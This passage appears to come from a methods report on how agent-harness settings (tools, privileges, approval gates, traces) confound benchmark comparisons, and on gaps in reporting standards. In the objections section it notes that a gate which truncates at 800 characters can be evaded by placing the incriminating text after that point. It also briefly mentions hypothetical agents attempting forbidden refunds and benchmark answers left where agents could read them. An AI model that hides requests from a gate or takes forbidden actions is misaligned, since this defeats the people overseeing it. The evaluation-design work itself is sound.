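| Model 2 | 76% | 74% |

Suppose Model 1 leads Model 2 by 6 points under configuration a and trails it by 4 under configuration b. One group publishes Model 1's score under a, 82%, and another publishes Model 2's score under b, 74%. Both describe their configurations in full. A reader who knows from other research that a raises scores by an average of 7 points over b subtracts 7 from the 8-point gap. This gives Model 1 a 1-point lead, which is wrong for both configurations.

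The reader knows from the groups' disclosures that the configurations differed, but two results are still missing. A crossed design supplies them because it runs every model under every configuration. Here the groups only need to add runs of Model 1 under configuration b and Model 2 under configuration a.

A common way to measure the interaction is to compute a residual for each combination of model m and configuration k:

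rₘₖ = yₘₖ − (mean of model m) − (mean of configuration k) + (overall mean)

In the example every residual is 2.5 points in size. If all residuals were zero, a single correction would work for every model. Wang and colleagues add up the squared effects in their medical tests to divide the total variation into four parts:

total = model + harness + interaction + repeated runs

Their "harness share" is the sum of the harness and interaction parts divided by the total. It includes the interaction because changing the harness can affect some models more than others, even if the average stays the same.

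*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* provides the strongest evidence that the choice of model matters far more than the harness on average. Its range of model effects is 5.2 times its range of harness effects. But the calculation has no term for the interaction between model and harness, so the 8.7-point harness effect is an average, and an individual model could gain or lose more. Even that average is larger than the gap between many leading models.

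*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a pre-registered comparison on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, that tested directly for an interaction and found a significant one. In the banking study, the evidence for an interaction was only suggestive (p = 0.07). Interactions are hard to detect because each estimate combines the sampling error of four results. The banking study had 156 cases per combination and success rates near 90%. If the results are independent, the standard error of a shift in the gap between two models is about 4.8 points, so the study could easily miss a shift of less than 9 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* also objects that many harness comparisons ran each combination only once or twice, so some apparent harness effects may be variation between repeated runs.

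Crossing two settings each for tools, privileges and gates gives eight configurations, or 1,600 runs with two models and 100 requests. The trace schema doesn't need to be crossed with them, because it changes what evaluators can count but not what the agent does, provided that the agent never sees the trace. At the average cost in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, about $1.84 per run, the 1,600 runs would cost about $3,000, though long tasks and expensive models could raise that considerably.

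### One set of scenarios in two pipelines

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes ran an evaluation in which they shared almost everything except the software. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues tested whether agents expose sensitive data during ordinary work, such as welcoming new employees or handling a refund. Each institute designed six scenarios and ran all twelve, ten times per model. Both used the same three unnamed models, scoring criteria and judge model.

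Their pipelines differed in several ways. Singapore's agent talked to the simulated user directly, while Korea's had to call a tool named `ask_user`. Singapore used imitation or local tool servers, some with only a subset of the real tools, and Korea used live or local ones. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages. These are the results on the six Singapore scenarios, with 60 runs per model in each pipeline:

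| Measure | Pipeline | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct runs | Singapore | 38.3% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Fully correct runs | Korea | 41.7% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| Fully safe runs | Singapore | 51.7% | 100% | 55.0% |
| Fully safe runs | Korea | 56.7% | 98.3% | 47.5% |

Model B was fully correct most often in Singapore's pipeline and least often in Korea's. Its rate was 23.3 points lower in Korea's, a difference of about 2.6 standard errors if the runs are independent. The evidence that the order of B and C really differs between the pipelines is weaker, because the gap between the two models shifts by 16.7 points, only about 1.3 standard errors.

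Counting only fully correct runs exaggerates the difference between the two pipelines. A run must meet every correctness criterion to count, so a few more missed criteria can make many more runs fail. Model B met 91.3% of the individual criteria in Singapore's pipeline and 85.6% in Korea's, a gap of 5.7 percentage points.

Model B leads the other two models on safety by more than 40 points in both pipelines, so readers can conclude that it was the safest of the three on these scenarios, but not that it was correct most often. They can judge this only because the institutes ran every model in both pipelines. If Singapore had tested only Model B and Korea only Model C, the published scores would have been 58.3% and 43.3%, and readers could not have known that Korea's pipeline favoured C.

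Baek and colleagues disclose the differences between the pipelines adequately, listing them side by side. But because the pipelines differ in all these ways at once, the data do not show which difference lowered Model B's score.

Singapore and Korea also counted runs differently on the six Korean scenarios. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs because they reached the limit, while Korea excluded none. Model C was fully correct in 65.4% of the remaining Singapore runs and 50.0% of the Korean runs. If Singapore had counted C's eight excluded runs as failures, its figure would have been 56.7%, and the 15-point gap would have shrunk by more than half.

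### Would a standard harness solve the problem?

Results would be easier to compare if everyone used the same configuration. Zhu and colleagues propose a framework that fixes memory, tool calls, the environment and the general structure of prompts across models, while each benchmark keeps its own tasks and tools. Every tool needs a declared type and declared side effects, and every environment needs a fixed version and a way to reset it. The specification has numbered versions, and evaluators do not compare scores from different versions. Zhu and colleagues liken the framework to a wind tunnel, which does not reproduce real flight but lets engineers measure a wing's contribution.

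A ranking from such a framework still holds only for the chosen configuration. In the example with two models, Model 1 would win under a standard based on configuration a, and Model 2 would win under one based on configuration b. The standard alone would not show that the other choice reverses the order.

A shared harness can also put some models at a disadvantage. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning between moves and compacted old messages instead of deleting them. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use both settings in model comparisons because it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and uses both settings in its products.

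OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, and if every provider chose its own settings, models would no longer be compared under a common configuration. The experiment still weakens Zhu and colleagues' argument that a controlled evaluation is like a written examination, and that a candidate who fails it is unlikely to succeed in practice. GPT-6 Astra with no reasoning scored 35.2% under the Standard harness and 96.7% with its provider's memory features, so a low score in a generic harness can be a poor guide to how the same model performs in a product.

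ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels each one. The Standard score shows how models compare under one minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score shows how well a model performs with the features its provider built for it. Running both costs more, but readers don't have to use one score as a substitute for the other.

Standardising a condition works best when evaluators can set it at a level where it doesn't affect results. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench ran its tasks with far more time, processor power and memory than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. If that holds for every model, the limits cannot favour one model over another.

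Zhu and colleagues propose a framework in which custom harnesses share an inference interface, a way of carrying out tool calls and a representation of memory. Two evaluations could meet these requirements but have different privileges and gates, such as payment limits and approval rules, so a standard for agents that act on accounts would have to specify those too.

### Whole products and large gaps

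The argument does not apply to a system comparison, because someone buying a complete product does not need to isolate the model's effect. A system comparison may also show the buyer a difference in cost that a model ranking would hide. On the website tasks, Kapoor and colleagues spent $171 on GPT-5 with SeeAct and $1,577 on Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse, but accuracy differed by only two points.

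But the buyer's conditions must match those of the test. If the shop gives the agent a narrower account or a different gate, it will be using a system that nobody tested. Putting a rival's model into a vendor's product also doesn't turn a product comparison into a model comparison. As Zhu and colleagues argue, this measures how well the model tolerates a harness designed for another model.

Under the bound, a gap larger than d plus the sampling error is enough to compare two results despite different configurations, but someone has to justify the value of d. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied more than twentyfold depending on how forbidden shortcuts were treated, so a tenfold gap between two models' time horizons could come from a difference in that scoring rule alone.

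It is also unclear whether better models need a smaller d. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models with each of seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses when the success threshold was 0.8 (a correlation of −0.73), but there was almost no relation when the threshold was 1 (+0.16). Ten models are too few to settle the question, so a leading model may still be sensitive to its harness.

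### The two refund studies side by side

Studies A and B used the same model and scored 82% and 64%. Suppose both groups now complete the same reporting form.

| Item | Study A | Study B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, harness and prompts | Versions published | As in Study A | Yes |
| Tasks and runs | 100 requests, one run each | As in Study A | Yes |
| Scorer | Compares the final database and ledger with the correct state | As in Study A | Yes |
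| Action surface | Refund tools 1.3, closed list. `look_up_order` includes earlier refunds | Refund tools 1.1, closed list. `look_up_order` omits earlier refunds | No |
| Privilege model | "Refund clerk" account, up to $100 per order. Resettable effects | "Refund clerk" account, up to $50 per order. Resettable effects | No |
| Task rules | The four refund rules. Violations count as failures | As in Study A | Yes |
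| Gating policy | A second model checks every refund. No answer means "deny" | The same model checks every refund and every database note. No answer means "deny" | No |
| Trace schema | Separate fields for requested and executed actions | Only calls that reach the payment service | No |
| Outcome linkage | No causal claim | The limit made 18 due refunds impossible. This follows from the account's settings | Not applicable |
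| Success | 82% | 64% | Not applicable |
| Forbidden refunds | 8 attempted, 6 blocked, 2 executed | 2 executed. Attempts and blocks not recorded | Executed only |

The form permits some comparisons and rules out others:

| Comparison | Permitted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the two complete systems | Yes | Same tasks and scorer. The gap is 18 points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 30 |
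| Forbidden refunds that took effect | Yes, for the complete systems | Both ledgers contain two. The payment limits differ, so this is no evidence about the model's care |
| Forbidden refunds attempted | No | Study B has no record of denied requests |
| Effect of the gate on success | No | The tools, the payment limit and the gate changed together |
| Study A's model and another model under Study A's conditions | Yes | Only the model changes |
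| Study A's model and another model under Study B's conditions | Only if the gap exceeds the bound | The configuration could explain the gap |

Suppose Study B had used a different model. The missing field could lower its score by up to 6 points, and the lower payment limit by up to 18. If the gate wrongly blocks 5% of notes and the agent cannot recover, checking notes would lower the score by about 4 more, so d = 28 points. With a gap of 18 points, Study A's model could be anywhere from 10 points worse to 46 points better, before sampling error.

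The form can narrow this range because it shows what differed between the studies and in which direction. If all three differences can only lower Study B's score, the configuration effect lies between 0 and 28 points in Study A's favour, and the model effect lies between −10 and 18. That assumption needs checking, since a tighter payment limit can also raise the score by blocking an agent's mistakes.

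With results for each request, the groups can compare the two original studies more closely. They can set aside the 18 due refunds above $50 and the 6 requests that depend on an earlier refund, assuming that these do not overlap. Suppose Study A's agent handled 62 of the other 76 requests correctly and Study B's handled 61. Then 17 points of the 18-point gap come from the 24 requests where the tools or payment limits could make a difference. The groups chose those 24 based on the studies' conditions, not their results, so the selection does not favour either study. The studies still used different gates for the remaining 76, and only new runs with the same gate would show whether that matters.

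## What existing reporting standards ask for

Readers could compare Studies A and B request by request because both groups had completed the same form. Six voluntary reporting standards published since 2025 cover some of the same information.

Two of the standards come from governments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, released AI 800-2 as a voluntary draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice* in July. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya. *Best Practice* is meant for third-party evaluators. It builds on AI 800-2 and still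 links to the draft version.

The other four come from researchers. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use benchmarks. Zhu and Cai list six things that every agent evaluation should report. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models, and opens it to comment for 60 days. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) defines the Portable Evaluation Record, a file format for evaluation results. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which maintains the format, and acknowledges that no standards body has recognised the format.

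The network's document also mentions a stricter demand from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign. The code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which is more general than a list of settings to publish. Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also covers agents, but it sets out a method for designing an assessment.

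### Coverage of the five items

In this table, "required" means the document asks evaluators to report or record the item. "Partly" means it asks for some of the item or for something broader, and "absent" means it has no entry for the item. A dash means no verdict.

| Document | Action surface | Privilege model | Gating policy | Trace schema | Outcome linkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Partly | Partly | — | Partly | Partly |
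| The network's best practice | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| Agentic Benchmark Checklist | Partly | Partly | — | — | — |
| Zhu and Cai's six items | Required | Required | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| VERSIO-AI, three core items | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Portable Evaluation Record, main blocks | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |

The network's row should be judged leniently because its document excludes agent evaluations from its scope. The document says its practices still apply to many agent evaluations, and it refers readers to NIST's draft and other guides for harness design and sandbox configuration.

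**Action surface.** Zhu and Cai ask evaluators to list tools and subagents as part of the harness. They don't ask for schemas or the format of results, so Study B could list the same five tools as Study A without revealing that its `look_up_order` leaves out earlier refunds. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist tells benchmark developers to "explicitly specify the correct tool or package versions in the prompt", but readers learn the versions only if the developers also publish the prompt. VERSIO-AI's core items are the exact model version, the capability level the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning mode was on. Its other ten items apply where relevant.

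**Privileges.** Zhu and Cai again have the most specific wording, which says evaluators should state how the environment is reset, "network access, credentials, and whether other people or live resources were affected". This would tell readers that Study A used a test shop, but not necessarily that its account could refund $100 per order and Study B's only $50. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist requires developers to clear leftover data between tasks and to isolate agents from the correct answers. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, had left its answers in the processor's memory, where agents could read them. But the checklist's rules are for building a benchmark, and developers can follow them without reporting which account the agent used. Similarly, the network recommends disabling internet access where it isn't essential, but does not list it among the settings to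 record.

**Gates.** The network asks evaluators to "document whether model safeguards are enabled or disabled" and to justify the choice. That would cover UK AISI's tests with OpenAI's classifiers off, but not the refund shop's gate, because the network defines safeguards as measures by AI developers. Zhu and Cai mention approval gates in describing what a harness contains, but not in their six items. They also ask for separate figures for "attempted, technically completed, policy-compliant, and externally verified outcomes". Readers could see from these figures that some attempted refunds never went through, but not whether a gate or a technical fault stopped them. For robots and laboratory equipment, Zhu and Cai also ask for details of interlocks, which are gates built into the hardware.

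The network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the environment, as well as the logs of any model used as a judge. Zhu and Cai ask them to archive action traces "subject to privacy and security constraints". Neither requires separate fields for requested and executed actions, so a log that records only executed actions, such as payments that went through, could pass as complete.

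The Portable Evaluation Record focuses more on what each entry can prove than on what to log. Under its rules, a customer's demand for a forbidden refund is not evidence that the agent attempted one. A confirmation from the payment service counts as evidence of the agent's behaviour only if the record also cites the agent's own call. The opinion of a language model, or of a panel of them, is never enough to make a claim "proven". None of the record's 14 main blocks is named for tools, privileges or gates, and the one called `controls` refers to legal and compliance frameworks. Koch and Wellbrock's minimum action-evidence bundle covers authority and gate decisions better, but for single actions rather than whole evaluations.

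**Linking behavior to outcomes.** NIST's draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims, while the network does not cover how to interpret results. In the Portable Evaluation Record, "proven" means that the evidence meets the format's rules for showing what the agent did. A record could prove that the agent skipped the refund policy in run 37 without showing that this caused the run to fail.

### How much evaluators disclose

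*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) audits the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four static ones, which pose questions or short coding problems without a multi-step environment. Before the audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi had compared two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code and still could not tell which score to cite.

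Each paper received 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) in each of five fields. Its score is the plain average of the fields that apply to it.

| Field | What full disclosure involves | Mean, agent papers | Mean, static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | Version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and exact environment image | 0.44 | Not applicable |
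| Inference settings | Model, sampling method and number of attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Named categories with counts, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| All applicable fields | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers reported what its runs cost or fully identified its environment. Several named a software image by a label that its owner can later attach to different contents, and none gave a digest, which is a fingerprint computed from the contents.

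In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores, the harness field raises the agent papers' average from 0.36 to 0.38, although they suggest that it lowers the average. The gap between the two groups comes mostly from cost and benchmark identity.

A single auditor scored every paper once, and this affected some results. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both state that the model always picked its most likely output and had one attempt per task, and both omit the software that ran the openly available models. SWE-bench received 0.5 for inference settings because of that omission, but AgentBench received 1. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three scores by one step. Three such changes would move the agent average by less than 0.04 or the static average by less than 0.1, so the gap between them would remain. But the twelve well-known papers are not a representative sample,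 and some predate current harnesses. The audit also doesn't cover later papers that report results on these benchmarks.

**No field covers privileges or gates.** The harness field is for a list of tools, and the published template gives `bash`, `edit` and `submit` as its example. Because `bash` is a shell, this list doesn't show what the agent could actually do. The digest of an environment image identifies the installed files and programs, but not what the agent's account may change or which websites it can reach. The template has counts for refusals, loops, tool errors, environment errors, timeouts and wrong final states, but not for legitimate actions that a gate blocked. Study B could therefore score 1 in every field without mentioning its $50 payment limit or the gate on its database notes.

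The failure breakdown also leads evaluators to make causal claims, since it covers why the agent failed each task but not how the evaluators established the reason. A count of "tool errors" may include runs in which a tool failed but the agent would have failed even if the tool had worked.

Other reviews also found poor disclosure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against their checklist and found reporting shortcomings in all ten. Gringras and Salahshoor examined a larger set of papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Among the 4,766 papers whose full text they could analyse, only 18.4% stated when the tests took place. Of the papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated in the full text whether it was on. Papers with accessible text were more often about medicine and less often from 2026 than the others, so current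 practice may differ. A language model extracted the data, although two people checked a sample of its labels.

### Repeated runs and reliability

A report could state all five items and still be based on a single run of each task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft lists the number of trials per task as one of several scoring settings and treats it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers run each task five times.

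Suppose two refund agents get the same score in a single run, each handling 70 of the 100 requests correctly. The first always fails the same 30 requests, while the second has a 70% chance of success on every request, independently in each run. Over five runs, the first agent handles the same 70 requests correctly every time, but the second handles only about 17 requests correctly in all five (0.7⁵ × 100). The shop could send the 30 requests the first agent fails to an employee, but it would not know which of the second agent's cases to check.

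At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per run, running 100 requests once each would cost about $184, and running them five times each would cost about $920. Running each request only once is therefore understandable when tasks are expensive, but the report should then state that each request was run once and not present the result as evidence of reliable performance.

The Princeton researchers base their advice on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. They consider these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. Their measure of reliability includes consistency between runs, robustness to small changes such as a reworded request, and the agent's ability to predict its own failures. Benchmark errors distort the measurement of that ability. An agent that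 solves a task and says it is confident looks overconfident if a faulty answer key marks it wrong. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, predictability improved for almost every agent.

The researchers also want NIST to give more weight to transcripts. The draft calls releasing transcripts an emerging practice, but the researchers consider it a prerequisite for assessing safety. In the τ-bench transcripts, the most common violation of the rules they checked was a wrong charge or refund. Many of these runs would count as failures in a success rate, but the rate would not show that money was involved.

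### Objections to fuller disclosure

**Details of a gate may help attackers.** Someone who knew that a product's gate cuts messages after 800 characters, as Im's did, could put the incriminating part of a request after that point. However, Im's readers needed the same detail to understand why the gate rejected valid changes. Keeping it secret would also give limited protection if attackers could find the cut-off by trial and error.

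One partial remedy is disclosure by category. The public report gives the kind of gate and its results, and the evaluators keep the exact settings for people they trust. For Study A, the division could look like this:

| Item | Public report | Outside evaluators only |
|---|---|---|
| Actions checked | Every refund | The exact matching rule |
| Who decides | A second model | Its version and prompt |
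| Information | Order, policy and conversation | How the software shortens long messages |
| No decision in time | Deny | The time limit |
| Results | Counts of attempted, blocked and executed refunds | Full traces of the blocked attempts |

The network's guidance is compatible with this approach, because evaluators can document something without publishing it. For instance, they have to record any attempts to bypass safeguards, including the methods used and their effects, but a public report could give the effects and withhold the methods.

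Categories can show that two gates differ, but not that they are the same. If Studies A and B both report that "a second model checks every refund", the two models may still have different prompts, which could change the scores. Readers would still need a value of d in the earlier bound that allows for this difference.

A company may want to keep its agent's configuration secret from competitors, for example because it spent months on the prompts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template therefore accepts a cryptographic hash of the system prompt in place of the text. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically work out a long text. Two groups that publish the same hash have almost certainly used the same prompt, but different hashes show only that something changed, even if it was a single comma. Hashing also fails to hide short values. Anyone could hash every whole-dollar limit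 up to $10,000 and see which one matches the published hash.

An outside evaluator with confidential access to both configurations could report details that a hash cannot show, for example, "The gates had different prompts but made the same decision on 98 of 100 test requests." Readers then have to trust the evaluator, so the report should name who had access, what they could inspect, and whether the company could change or block their conclusions. METR, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had the right to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

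**Forms take time to fill in.** Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that VERSIO-AI's core items take about two sentences in a typical paper. A full account of the conditions takes longer. The example entries for Study A's tools, privileges, gate and traces fill 37 table rows. Many of these entries would stay the same in the group's next evaluation, and software can fill in others. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines for two open-source harnesses to save a file of settings at the end of each run. They expect each result to take almost no extra work once a group has set this up.

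These are the proposers' own estimates, and neither paper tested how long other groups need. The time has to be weighed against the work that poor disclosure causes for others, such as the afternoon Moghadasi and Ghaderi spent on two reports without reaching an answer. Leaderboard maintainers could also move some of the work to the submission stage, where it is easy to enforce, by accepting a settings file with each submission, checking that it is complete and displaying which fields it discloses.

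**A completed form may contain false statements.** Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers they checked. They compared the papers with code repositories and did not rerun anything, so they could have missed a false statement that was consistent with the repository. Their checking program tests only whether each field is present and has the right type, so it would accept a model temperature of 999.

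The Portable Evaluation Record has stronger checks. Software can rebuild the record from the underlying evidence and compare the rebuilt version with the original. In one test, Bousetouane changed a recommendation from "block" to "pass", and the software rejected the altered record. But as Bousetouane acknowledges, a successful check does not show that the evidence came from a real run, so a record built from invented evidence could pass.

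Generating fields automatically from the run reduces copying mistakes and makes it harder to leave out an awkward setting, but the fields' accuracy depends on where the software gets the information. For example, a field copied from Claude's settings page would not have shown the unapproved email drafts that Michael and Roesner found. A field computed from the trace would have shown them if the trace recorded approvals as separate events. Evaluators should therefore fill automatic fields from recorded events where possible, and check the rest with a few test calls before the runs. For the shop's payment limit, one attempted refund of $101 would show whether the account stops at $100.
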